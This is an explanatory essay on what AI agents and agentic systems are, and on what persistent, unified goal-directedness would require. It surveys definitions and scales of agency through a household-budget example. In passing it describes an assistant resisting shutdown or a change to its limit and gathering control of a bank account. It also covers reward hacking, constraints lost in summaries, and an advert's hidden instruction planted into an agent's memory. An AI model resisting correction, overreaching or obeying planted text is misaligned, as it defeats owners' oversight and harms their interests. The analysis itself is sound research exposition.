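# AI agents and agentic systems: what unified, persistent goal-directedness would require

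## What an AI agent is, and what is in question

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses and takes actions through software tools to complete a task. The tools let the model search the web, run code, send an email or pay a bill, and the model receives the result of each action before choosing the next. An agentic system consists of one or more such models together with their tools, their stored notes and the control code, which engineers also call a harness or a scaffold. Control code is the ordinary software that runs the model, carries out the actions it chooses and saves its notes.

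The word "agent" usually implies more when it refers to a person. A woman saving for a house is still saving next month. She considers the house when she chooses a holiday, and no part of her works to spend what another part saves. Researchers disagree about whether any AI system is an agent in this fuller sense, and about what it would take for a system to become one.

Even the thinner sense has no settled definition. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) reports that some customers use "agent" for systems that work independently over long periods, and others for software that follows a fixed script. Anthropic calls both agentic systems and reserves "agent" for those in which the model directs its own process. The programmer Simon Willison, in a short comment on that essay, also titled *Building effective agents*, complained that most people who say "agent" assume everyone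 else shares their definition. His preferred definition is something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds planning, adaptation to uncertain outcomes and "little to no human oversight". A system doing a five-minute job can meet any of the last three definitions. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, is stricter and requires an agent to have memory that carries over from one interaction to the next, so a language model by itself does not qualify.

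### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model turns text into more text. Software cuts the input into tokens, which are whole numbers standing for words or pieces of words. The model produces new tokens one after another, and the software turns them back into text. The output depends on the input and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. Much of the training of agents is divided into episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task, from the opening prompt to a stopping point. The training program then scores the attempt and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

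Between calls the model keeps nothing. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, tells them to send the full conversation every time, and mentions that the earlier replies in it need not have come from Claude at all. A programmer can write a reply that the model never gave, and the model will carry on from there. (A feature in beta testing holds the conversation on Anthropic's side for a few minutes, which saves the resending.)

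Control code makes an agent out of this. Suppose a family has a household assistant, an AI agent with access to their email, calendar, web browser and bank account, and one of them types that the kitchen tap is leaking and asks it to book a plumber this week. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the steps for OpenAI's coding agent, and with different tools they fit the plumber just as well:

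1. The control code puts together a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the family's request.
2. The model's output is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, in this case a web search for plumbers nearby.
3. The control code runs the search and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. It sends the whole lengthened prompt back to the model, which now requests a look at the calendar, then an email to a plumber, and so on.
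5. When the output contains no further tool call and only a message ("The plumber is coming on Thursday at ten"), the loop ends.

The model produces text requests to open a web page or a calendar, perhaps hundreds of times in a single run, but never opens them itself.

Researchers describe the model's part in the loop as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a study of how agents slip out of control, writes the policy as π(a | H), where H is the agent's working context at step t, made up of the observations and actions so far, and a is the next action, drawn from the policy. Details of this family and this leaking tap can affect the next action only through H. If two runs of the same model have the same text in context, the probabilities of the next action are the same, whatever happened beforehand.

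H cannot grow forever, because a model's context window limits how many tokens, input and output together, it can handle in one call. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory, and Anthropic now gives its size as up to a million tokens, depending on the model. Booking a plumber needs a small fraction of that. On longer jobs, the control code uses compaction, which replaces the full record with a summary. Notes saved in files can outlast the run. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model can have the control code save text, and a later run starts by reading it. The tool comes with a warning to the model that its context "might be reset at any moment".

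Apart from changes to the outside world, such as an appointment in a plumber's diary, a later run can therefore inherit only two things from an earlier one. These are the model's weights, which are the same for every family that uses it, and any text that a person or program puts back into the context.

### From a plumber to a budget

A month later the family makes a second request, which is to keep their monthly bills under 400 dollars from now on. Any one step, such as reading a bill, comparing two tariffs or cancelling a subscription, is about as difficult as finding a plumber, but the job has no end. The loop stops when the model produces a message with no tool call, so something has to start it again each time a new bill arrives. Foster observes that software engineering has good accounts of programs that run until they finish and of services that wait for requests, but not of something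 that pursues a goal on and off for years. Foster also asks when such a goal counts as satisfied and when the agent should abandon it.

The limit also has to be present in every run. The weights contain nothing about this family's 400 dollars, so the figure survives only as text, which can get lost. *The Missing Boundary* traces one form of loss of control to summaries that record enough progress to keep a task on course but leave out what the agent must not do. For example, a note might read "Electricity contract switched, streaming service cancelled, waiting for an offer on faster internet." A run that starts from this note can continue the work and then accept an internet offer that takes the total to 430 dollars. A summary that retains the limit avoids the problem, and the paper does not identify summarising itself as the cause.

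The second request also affects other jobs. For example, the plumber might recommend a maintenance plan at 30 dollars a month while fixing the tap. This would have been only a plumbing question before the second request, but now it also bears on the budget, even if it comes up in a different conversation with a different family member.

A utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes that are preferable, shows the contrast more exactly. For the first request it could be as simple as 1 if a plumber is booked for this week and 0 if not. For the second, a first attempt would be

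U = u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …

where each u is 1 for a month with bills under 400 dollars and 0 for any other month. The sum has no last term. Whoever writes it down must also decide how much a month next year counts against the present one, and whether a bill of 401 dollars is as bad as a bill of 900. The family's sentence settles neither. Nor does it follow that an assistant which handles the request well has any such function inside it. Whether its behaviour would fit one is a separate matter, and a disputed one.

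### Persistence and two kinds of unity

The second request combines three properties that are easy to confuse. Persistence over time means that the same goal keeps guiding behaviour through a long task, despite interruptions and distractions, so in month nine the assistant is still working to the 400-dollar limit. Unity across tasks means that behaviour in different tasks and conversations serves one set of goals, so the assistant also applies the limit when somebody asks about plumbing or birthday presents. Unity across parts means that all the system's components serve the same goals and do not undo one another's work. For example, the components might be an AI agent that looks for cheaper tariffs, another that makes the payments, and an orchestrator that divides up the work and directs them both.

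An assistant could have persistence and nothing else. Suppose a scheduled job checks the family's bills against the limit on the first of every month, but in other conversations the same assistant signs the family up for whatever they ask about. Within the monthly job, the agent in charge of tariffs moves the family to a contract with cheap electricity at night, while the agent in charge of comfort sets the heating to run all afternoon. This sort of persistence is easy to achieve, and even a standing order at a bank has it.

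An assistant might favour saving money in every conversation, whether about plumbers, holidays or groceries, because training left that tendency in its weights. Its behaviour would then be unified across tasks. But during any one long job, the tendency could wear off after a few hundred steps as search results and emails pile up in the context. Its parts could also work against each other. One agent could reserve the quickest option and another could cancel it for the cheapest, so the family would still save money, but late and after some waste.

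Unity across parts can likewise occur without persistence over time. For example, one agent may search for plumbers, a second check the calendar and a third make the booking, all cooperating perfectly to get a plumber to the house by Thursday. When the job ends, the software discards the record, and the next conversation serves a different goal.

A system with all three properties is a unified persistent agent. The goal that unifies it need not be the one its users gave it. The assistant receives the 400-dollar limit as text specific to this family. A tendency that training put into the weights, such as finishing quickly or pleasing whoever is asking, would affect the assistant's behavior in every household at once, without any saved notes. So an assistant can be bad at keeping the family's goal and still have a lasting goal.

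### Why it matters whether goals last

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that resist correction or gather money, computing power and influence that nobody meant them to have. One source of the worry is the thesis that some subgoals, most obviously staying in operation, are useful for almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put it forward in 2012, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) restates it. If the household assistant aimed at as many months as possible under 400 dollars, being switched off in March would prevent it from adding any months from April on, and so would a decision by the family to raise the limit. More control over the bank account would help it. The argument doesn't depend on malice, but it does depend on a goal that extends well beyond the present run. An assistant whose only aim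 is to book a plumber this week could also benefit from avoiding interruption, but only until the booking is made, and it would have no use for influence next year.

The argument also depends on unity. Money that an assistant sets aside in one conversation is no use in its other conversations if it pursues different goals there, and a system whose parts have conflicting goals is poorly equipped to carry out a long plan against its owners. So the less a system resembles a unified persistent agent, the weaker this argument becomes. Other dangers remain. Reward hacking, in which a system exploits a badly specified measure of success, can happen within a single short task. And the assistant that overspends when a summary drops the limit causes harm because it lacks persistence.

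People who hand long jobs to AI agents have the opposite complaint, that the goals do not last long enough. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*, agents forget some of their instructions as they run longer, and businesses want this fixed. The article quotes Anthropic as saying that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". Developers are therefore trying to give agents the lasting goals that the argument about resisting correction assumes. A family that wants its assistant to hold to 400 dollars through nine months of tempting offers also wants it to switch to 500 without fuss when they change their minds, and an assistant that does the first will not necessarily do the second.

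### The main views

There are several views of what a system needs in order to have goals that last and hold together. On one view, this depends on how the system is built, and a model becomes a lasting agent when it has memory, a stored goal and a loop that keeps running. On a second, agency is a matter of degree along several scales, so a system can have a lot of it in one respect and little in another. On a third, a system is an agent if ascribing goals to it predicts what it does better than the alternatives, whatever its internal workings. Decision theorists look for consistent preferences, meaning choices that a single utility function can describe. Some philosophers hold that lasting agency requires commitments, which are plans that the agent adopts and does not reopen at every step without a reason. Anyone defending one of these views must also specify whether the goals belong to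 the model, one conversation, the character that the model plays or the system as a whole.

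## The view that the difference lies in how the system is built

Many engineers distinguish AI agents from agentic systems by their parts. On this view, an AI agent is a model that calls a few tools to finish one job, while an agentic system is a standing group of models with a shared memory.

Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, drew this line in a form that several later papers repeat. They use "AI agent" for a single system, usually a language model with tools, that carries out a bounded task such as sorting email or finding a slot for a meeting. "Agentic AI" is their term for a group of specialised agents that divide a larger goal into subtasks, share a memory that outlasts any one step, and coordinate their work. (This is narrower than "agentic system", which can contain just one model.)

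They illustrate the difference with a house. The AI agent is like a smart thermostat, which runs the heating or cooling to hold a temperature somebody has set. It may learn when people are usually out, but it doesn't communicate with the rest of the house. In the agentic version, separate agents handle weather forecasts, the family's schedule, energy prices, security and backup power, and they send each other messages. When the weather agent forecasts a heatwave, the energy agent has the house cooled on solar power before electricity becomes expensive. All the agents serve one high-level goal that combines comfort, safety and energy efficiency.

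### One goal and several agents

In a second example from Sapkota and colleagues, a university team's goal is to apply for a grant from the US National Science Foundation. The orchestrator divides the work among four agents. One retrieves previously funded proposals and extracts their structure, another summarises recent literature, a third matches the team's objectives to the wording of the foundation's call for proposals, and a fourth formats the document according to the rules.

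Some of these jobs depend on each other. The methods have to suit the objectives, for instance, and the orchestrator has to make them match and keep the style consistent. The shared memory stores drafts, colleagues' comments and the foundation's templates, so the work can continue over several sessions.

The goal of winning the grant reaches an agent only if the orchestrator or the shared memory supplies it. The formatting agent, for example, could do its entire job with a page limit and a list of headings, without any text explaining why anyone wants the money.

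### Executing a policy and generating one

Foster draws the line in a different place, regardless of the number of agents. For Foster, an agentic system has four properties. It is persistent, meaning it runs for a long time and accumulates state that affects what it does later. It is autonomous, meaning it can start an action without waiting for a request. It is goal-directed. It also works in an open environment, where it has to interpret tools and events without being given a complete model of them beforehand. Foster grants that each property is old. Background programs have long acted without prompting, and planning software has long pursued objectives. Having all four in one general-purpose system is new, but Foster locates the deeper difference in how the behaviour comes about.

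The contrast case is an operator in Kubernetes, software that companies use to run programs across many computers. An operator is a small control program that compares the system's state with the state an engineer asked for and corrects any difference. If the engineer asked for three copies of a web server and one crashes, the operator starts another. It can do this for years with no one watching. Foster still does not count it as an agent, because it executes a policy, a mapping from observations to corrections, that a developer fixed before it ran. An AI agent told to "keep the website up" might read the error logs, discover that a payment company has changed its data format, and write a fix. Nobody specified that course of action in advance, so the agent generated its policy at run time.

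The word "policy" can mislead here, because a language model with fixed weights is a fixed policy in the usual sense. Foster concedes this and claims only that designers no longer have to describe the task formally or list the useful behaviours. Programs that plan as they run are not new either. A quarter of a century ago, a program called the Remote Agent drew up plans aboard a spacecraft, but engineers had first written down the possible states, the available actions and their effects. An AI agent has to work out during the job what a tool will do and whether it can undo the result. Foster therefore arranges systems along a continuum, from fixed procedures through adjustable policies and planners to open-ended generators, and reserves the word "agency" for the open-ended generators.

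The resulting definition has four parts, (G, Π, M, E). For the household assistant with the monthly budget, they are roughly these:

- G, the goal specification, is the family's sentence about 400 dollars.
- Π, the policy generator, is the model, which turns the goal and the latest information into plans or single actions.
- M, the memory, is whatever the assistant has saved from earlier runs.
- E, the environment interface, is the set of actions it can take and observations it can receive through the bank account, the inbox and the browser.

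Foster presents this as a way to divide the problem and leaves the formal model for later work. G may be partial and may change over time, so a system whose goal changes every week can satisfy the definition just as well as one that keeps the same budget for years.

### Definitions that conflict

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to clarify the vocabulary. Its paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) examines existing definitions from 18 sources, according to a trade-press article, PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. All 18 mention objectives and outputs. The paper also reports that industry uses "AI agents" and "agentic AI" interchangeably, and says this causes much confusion. An OECD post of March 2026, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, calls the terms "closely related,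 but not interchangeable". Its definition of agentic AI resembles the one based on groups of agents, but adds that the group works over extended periods with little supervision.

| Source | "AI agent" | "Agentic AI" or "agentic system" |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, December 2024 | A model that directs its own process and use of tools | Wider term, which also covers models in a fixed script |
| Sapkota and colleagues, May 2025 | One system with tools and a bounded task | Several specialised agents with shared memory and coordination |
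| OECD, February 2026 | A system that perceives and acts with some autonomy towards specific goals | Usually several coordinated agents with complex, longer-lasting objectives |
| Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, March 2026 | Already agentic if it pursues goals with tools | A system that plans and carries out many steps with minimal human intervention |
| Foster, October 2026 | A goal, a policy generator, a memory and an environment interface | The same thing |

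A lone assistant that uses tools and keeps notes therefore counts as agentic for Anthropic, for Osmond and Jego, and for Foster, but not as agentic AI in the other two rows. The sources also differ on the thermostat, which Sapkota and colleagues treat as the model case of an AI agent. According to PPC Land, the OECD paper cites it as an example of autonomy without agency, because it runs without human help but cannot reason about its goals.

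Osmond and Jego, who compared eleven regulatory and industry frameworks, think some of these choices have legal consequences. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, reserves the term "agentic AI" for an orchestrator that coordinates subagents. Osmond and Jego argue that a single model with tools can already act on the world over many steps, and that rules written only for more elaborate systems would exempt it.

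Osmond and Jego also reject describing autonomy in degrees. The EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST both refer to "varying levels of autonomy", but Osmond and Jego see autonomy as a change of structure, from a single pass through a model to a loop that acts and observes. This is right about the loop, which a system either has or lacks, but less convincing about everything else, including the differences of degree that graded accounts of agency start from. Their own definition requires "minimal human intervention", which is surely a matter of degree, and they describe a small model with a loop and access to a database as "highly agentic".

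*Emergence of Agentic AI* (Haque, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) contains a different ambiguity. It first defines agentic AI as an "autonomous artificial entity", then in the next sentence describes an "ecosystem of autonomous agents" under a central orchestrator. Because the definition allows both a single entity and an ecosystem, readers cannot tell from it whether the parts have one set of goals.

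### What keeps a personal assistant going

By late 2026, a product close to the household assistant with a standing budget was on sale. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, on 29 September, and its *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents". The Japanese version of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), adds that each dot has its own computer in the cloud, learns from feedback, connects to more than 4,000 apps and can work around the clock towards the user's goals. Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* for Axios, reported that the user supplies a goal and sets limits on what the dot may do alone. The dot then works in the background and contacts the user when it needs a decision. Each user had one dot at launch, and OpenAI planned to offer teams of dots later.

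In December OpenAI extended Dots to a cheaper subscription. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* refers to "ongoing responsibilities" and gives examples. In one, which resembles the case of the family with the 400-dollar limit, the dot notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, it notices that the price of a television the user bought a few weeks ago has dropped by 300 dollars, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The journalist Casey Newton tried a dot at work. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), it turned down a radio request that clashed with Newton's schedule and helped with an insurance form by finding the lease and checking budget documents.

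Meta released Muse to ordinary consumers first. Fried describes a range of such assistants that people use to book travel and cancel subscriptions. Muse is free, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that the company plans to take a cut of transactions. Meta would then earn more when users buy more, so its interests would differ from those of a family trying to save, although this doesn't show that Muse favours spending.

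The parts that carry a long job from one run to the next are fairly humble.

Stored notes preserve what an agent found out in earlier runs. ChatGPT has a background process, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", that builds a memory from past conversations. OpenAI explains that memories saved in a simple list tended to become outdated. Files can also preserve information between runs. Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (2026) attributes much of the difference between a chatbot and OpenClaw, an agent that people could run on an always-on laptop, to OpenClaw having its own computer.

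A task list records which subtasks remain. A scheduler starts a run at a set time, and an event trigger starts one when, for example, an email arrives. ChatGPT Work, another OpenAI agent, can run scheduled tasks at fixed times or "whenever a monitored event occurs", according to *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026).

With these parts, an assistant could handle the family's bills as follows. An internet bill for $47 arrives on a Tuesday and triggers a run. The control code puts the bill into the model's context, with a note that $365 of the $400 limit is already committed. The bill would bring the total to $412, so the model requests a search for cheaper tariffs and an email to the provider. It then adds "check for a reply on Friday" to the task list, and the run ends. No model works on the family's budget until Friday, and only some lines of text and a timer connect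 the two runs.

### Memory without a lasting goal

Dots don't fit neatly into the division between AI agents and agentic AI. Sapkota and colleagues attribute only short-term continuity within a task to a single agent, and continuity across the stages of a longer job to groups of agents. Yet to its user, a dot is a single assistant with a long memory and standing duties, whatever runs behind it. Putting lasting memory and the number of agents under one label hides the fact that they are separate design choices.

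A more serious difficulty is that the assistant can have a persistent memory without having a persistent goal. Memory makes it better at whatever it is currently doing. If it remembers the family's bills, passwords and card details, it can use them to keep to the budget, but it can just as easily use them to sign the teenage son up for a third streaming service when he asks.

An agent can also pick up somebody else's goal through its memory. Foster points out that an agent interprets outside content, such as a web page or an email, with the same machinery it uses for its owner's instructions. An attacker can therefore plant text that ends up in memory and redirects the agent long afterwards, and better memory would only make the problem last longer. For example, if an advertisement contains a hidden instruction to prefer one electricity company, and the assistant copies it into its notes,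 every later run may read it.

Foster partly answers this by defining "memory" more narrowly. Any process has state, but Foster counts state as memory only if the system interprets it as part of its continuing identity, including its commitments and goals. Memory of this kind would include the goal. But a folder of notes would then count as memory only if the model interpreted the notes that way, and we would have to look at the model's behaviour to find out, because a diagram of the architecture can't show it.

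A system can also keep a goal for a long time while ranking low on the engineers' scales. The thermostat and the Kubernetes operator both rank low, yet they hold the same target for as long as they have power, with little more memory than the target itself. The features that raise a system's rank, such as the ability to reinterpret a vague instruction or revise a plan, also give its goal more opportunities to change. Sapkota and colleagues rate the goal flexibility of AI agents as low and that of agentic AI as high, because agentic AI "decomposes and adapts goals". That flexibility may well be useful, but it does not show that a system's goals persist.

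### Several agents can be less unified than one

Adding coordinated agents does not guarantee unity across parts either. The smart home has a single high-level goal only as long as comfort, safety and energy efficiency are compatible. On a hot evening when electricity is expensive, they conflict, and somebody has to decide how much discomfort to accept to save money. If each agent receives only its own share of the goal, the division of labour that makes the system capable also creates this conflict, whereas a thermostat with one target has nothing to trade off.

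Advocates of the distinction are aware of this. Sapkota and colleagues list misalignment between agents and the spread of errors from one to another among the challenges for agentic AI, and Haque and colleagues list conflicting goals. Foster sees the central unsolved problem in combining agents as what must carry over when one agent hands work to another: authority, budget, constraints, deadlines and the right to call the work off. The agent that receives the work may have different goals from the agent that assigned it, and may keep running after that agent has stopped. The family's 400-dollar limit can get lost between two agents as easily as between two runs.

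These are arguments and lists of risks, not measurements of how often groups of agents stop working toward the same goal. An orchestrator that repeats the goal to every subagent and checks their results might well keep the work directed at that goal better than a single agent with an overcrowded context. So we can infer little from the number of agents about how consistently a system pursues its goal. Whether a group can itself be one agent is a separate question.

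### What the distinction is for

Engineers can fairly reply that they were not trying to settle what an agent is. Sapkota and colleagues want builders to match the system to the problem, so that they don't assign one agent to a job that needs coordination or set up an orchestrator and five subagents to sort email. The two kinds of system also need different benchmarks and safety procedures.

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same taxonomy to address accountability. Most methods for explaining AI decisions explain the output of one static model. In a group of agents, a small error by one can pass through several others before anyone sees a result, so an investigator needs a record of the whole system. Tracing a failure is difficult even with such a record. Foster cites evidence that frontier models cannot reliably identify which agent made the decisive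 mistake, or at which step.

The reply also has support from people who take the philosophy seriously. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 philosophical papers on the ethics of AI agents for software engineers in *(No) Separation of Concerns*. They accept "agentic AI" as a technical term but warn that agency "means something rather different in philosophy and ethics", where it concerns intentions and actions caused by mental states.

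The defence is weaker when engineers make claims that go beyond design. Sapkota and colleagues call "autonomous goal setting" the primary capability of agentic AI, although a person sets the overall goal in both the smart home and the grant application. Choosing subtasks is a much smaller achievement than choosing what to pursue. An architecture can show that a system has somewhere to store a goal and a way to resume work on it, but not that the system has a goal of its own. A simple architecture doesn't rule one out either, since a lasting tendency could lie in the weights.

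For many practical purposes, an engineer can leave this question open. Foster recommends enforcing the most important limits outside the policy generator, in a mechanism small enough to verify. In the family's case, the payment software could block any transaction that would take the month's bills above 400 dollars, whatever the model outputs. That limit would hold even if the assistant had no lasting goal.

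## The view that agency comes in degrees

Definitions of agency disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent, and a yes or no answer would reveal little about how it differs from a household assistant or a cat. Some researchers therefore grade systems on several scales. Dung (2025) gives a philosophical argument for this approach in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. If only humans counted as agents, or if nearly everything did, the concept could not describe how a cat differs from a chess program. A single scale would not be enough either, because one system may plan far ahead but need people to carry out its plans, while another acts independently but hardly plans ahead.

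Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give a practical reason for treating agency as a matter of degree. Regulators who applied the same standards to every AI agent would burden harmless systems or leave dangerous ones with too little oversight.

Writing on AI governance began to treat agency as a matter of degree in 2023. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) described systems as becoming more agentic, and insisted that people remain responsible for preventing harm even if a system has some agency. Shavit and colleagues (2023) described agentic systems as ones whose actions "consistently contribute towards achieving goals over an extended period of time", without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. The degree to which a system fits this description became known as its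 "agenticness". In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) assess it by goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and autonomy. They find that unpredictable environments and limited adaptability are the main causes of unreliability in operation, a pattern that a single overall score would hide.

### Dung's five dimensions

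Goal-directedness is the most basic of Dung's dimensions. At the minimal level, a system aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and tries to maintain them when something disturbs them. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Dung ascribes a goal wherever doing so helps to predict or explain behaviour. A bacterium qualifies, but a pocket calculator doesn't, since there is no state it keeps seeking out. The high level requires a system to represent how good each outcome is, separately from how likely each action is to produce it. It then chooses the action a with the highest expected value,

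Σ P(o | a) × V(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P is probability and V is value. A system that acts from habit has learned only which actions tend to pay off. Psychologists distinguish the two in animals by making a reward less valuable and watching whether the animal still works for it. With the household assistant, the family could mention halfway through the job that the tap has stopped leaking, and see whether it goes on emailing plumbers.

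Autonomy begins with the ability to start acting without a prompt. Animals and computer-controlled characters in video games have this ability, but ChatGPT in its basic form does not. To score high on autonomy, a system must also rely more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in, and be able to develop goals that nobody intended it to have. Cats develop such goals when they acquire new preferences.

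Efficacy, Dung's term for direct impact on the world, is lower the more a system relies on humans. A language model that only produces text has none. A system that acts while a person supervises and corrects it has a little, and one that acts successfully on the physical world without help or monitoring has a lot. Dung accepts the implication that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency.

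To plan, a system must have learned to do some things because of what they make possible later. The further ahead it can plan, the higher it scores. Dung points out that a chatbot's planning is severely limited if it cannot carry knowledge from one dialogue into another.

Acting for reasons is the most demanding dimension. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine with different motives and revise in light of evidence, and if it can consider its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them. Dung leaves open whether these abilities are necessary and assumes that they don't require consciousness.

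On this account, a system must still have minimal goal-directedness to be an agent at all. A robot that moves at random may start by itself and knock things over, but it is not an agent because its movements aren't directed at any goal. Among systems that meet this requirement, system A has more agency than system B only if A scores at least as high on all five dimensions and higher on at least one. If each scores higher than the other on at least one dimension, neither has more agency overall.

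### Scoring the household assistant

The family's two requests draw on different parts of the assistant's profile.

| Dimension | Booking a plumber | Keeping bills under 400 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: it tries another plumber if one is busy | Minimal, provided it defends the limit in all the situations where the limit matters |
| Autonomy | None needed: a message from the family starts the job | Minimal: a timer or a new bill starts each run |
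| Direct impact | Low: it sends emails under supervision, and a person mends the tap | Low: it switches contracts under supervision |
| Planning | A few days | Months or years |
| Acting for reasons | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The biggest changes are in autonomy and planning, and both require only a timer and saved notes, not a different model. Nobody has to intervene when the July bill arrives. Even though somebody set the timer, that seems to be enough for Dung's minimal level of autonomy, as long as the scheduler counts as part of the system. If we score the model alone, it still needs a prompt to act.

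Dung scores systems, not the tasks they are given, so an assistant that has a scheduler still has minimal autonomy when it books a plumber. Asking an assistant to plan years ahead does not make it capable of doing so. Better evidence of that ability would be that it paid a 30-dollar exit fee in March, when the budget had room, to avoid a price rise in June. Its reasons are harder to assess. The assistant may write that a maintenance plan would break the budget, but this alone doesn't show that it holds the belief or could reconsider it. Dung suggests combining verbal reasoning of this kind with tests of the system's internal representations.

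### Scales for regulators and engineers

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agency on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Each has levels from 0 to 5, and none requires anything like human mental states. They adapted the autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. The "principal" in that scale is whoever directs the system, usually a person.

| Level of autonomy | What the system does | Example |
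|---|---|---|
| A.0 None | Acts only as the principal dictates | |
| A.1 Restricted | Automates one task, with direct oversight of the rest | |
| A.2 Partial | Automates several tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| A.3 Intermediate | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | AlphaGo; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| A.4 High | Does everything alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Waymo's self-driving car |
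| A.5 Full | Does everything without oversight | |

Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, reached through people, or physical. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one goal directly, through balancing many subgoals, to generating new goals without limit. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. Waymo's car scores higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy and efficacy, the same on goal complexity, and lower on generality, so neither is simply more agentic. Both systems are old, but the comparison shows how the method works.

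The profiles also depend on the definitions. Dung denies that a language model without tools has even minimal autonomy or efficacy. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 on both, because they count the ability to answer without step-by-step guidance as autonomy and influence on readers as efficacy. A regulator therefore could not use a score from one framework in the other.

Engineers at IBM Research offer a third set of scales. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, say that a system has "functional agency" if it meets three conditions. It must generate actions towards some objective using information from its environment. It must represent how actions relate to outcomes. And when that relationship changes, it must adapt its behaviour so that it does at least as well as before. They grade each condition and apply the grades to a language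 model:

| Condition | Levels, from low to high | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Action generation | Reactive (uses the latest observation), stateful (uses a summary of what has happened), epistemic (uses flexible knowledge and beliefs) | Stateful |
| Outcome model | Association (correlations), intervention (effects of acting), counterfactual (what would have happened otherwise) | Association |
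| Adaptation | Contextual (responds to context), parametric (updates the rule for acting), reflective (rethinks how to learn and act) | Contextual |

A thermostat does not qualify, because it has no outcome model of its own and cannot adapt if somebody connects the heating switch to the air conditioning. The grade of "association" seems too low for a language model in a loop, because the household assistant can email a provider, see that asking for a discount worked, and try the same with the next one, which involves learning the effects of its own actions. Miehling and colleagues themselves expect whole systems to achieve more than their models do alone, by interacting with the environment and with other agents.

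Functional agency is autonomy in choosing the means to a goal, and someone else may set the goal. An assistant told to get a tap fixed can choose the plumber without deciding whether the tap matters. The conditions for functional agency also don't require the assistant to have the same objective a month later.

### Where a threshold might lie

Other philosophers think that agents differ from other systems in kind, not only in degree. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) want a test that separates agents from systems with some agent-like qualities, because people trust agents and give them responsibilities but only rely on machines. They adopt Helen Steward's description of agents as "entities that things can be up to". For example, it is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair.

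On their account, an agent's history, repertoire of possible actions and environment all influence what it does and which goals it forms, and its actions and goals change all three in turn. An agent must also be able to develop new goals while pursuing its original ones. It doesn't have to be alive or conscious. They reject a stricter test based on beliefs and desires because it would exclude most animals.

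Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply this to Coscientist, a language-model system from 2023 that designed and ran chemistry experiments. Coscientist falls short because it has a fixed set of four tools and discards its history after each experiment. Simulated characters built by another team that year come closer. They accumulate memories, reflect on them and change their plans, for instance after an invitation to a Valentine's party. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters could count as genuine agents inside their simulated town. An assistant that books one plumber and forgets the job would fall short as Coscientist does, but one that keeps notes for years, learns to use new tools and forms new goals from its experience would be a serious candidate for agency. It would be difficult to show that the new goals came from its own history rather than its designers' instructions.

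*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets a much harder test, with three necessary conditions. Individuality means that the system itself maintains its boundary with its surroundings. A bacterium does this through a network of chemical processes, each of which depends on others in the network to keep going. Normativity means that the system's own organisation determines what counts as success or failure. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad because of what each does to that network.

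The remaining condition, interactional asymmetry, means that the system is an active source of its interaction with the world. They write it as

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)  
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)  
Δp = H_T(S), with p in Q

where S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions governing how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. The third says that, over some period T, the system changes some of those conditions, p. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in much the same way, but the diver's muscles brought the fall about.

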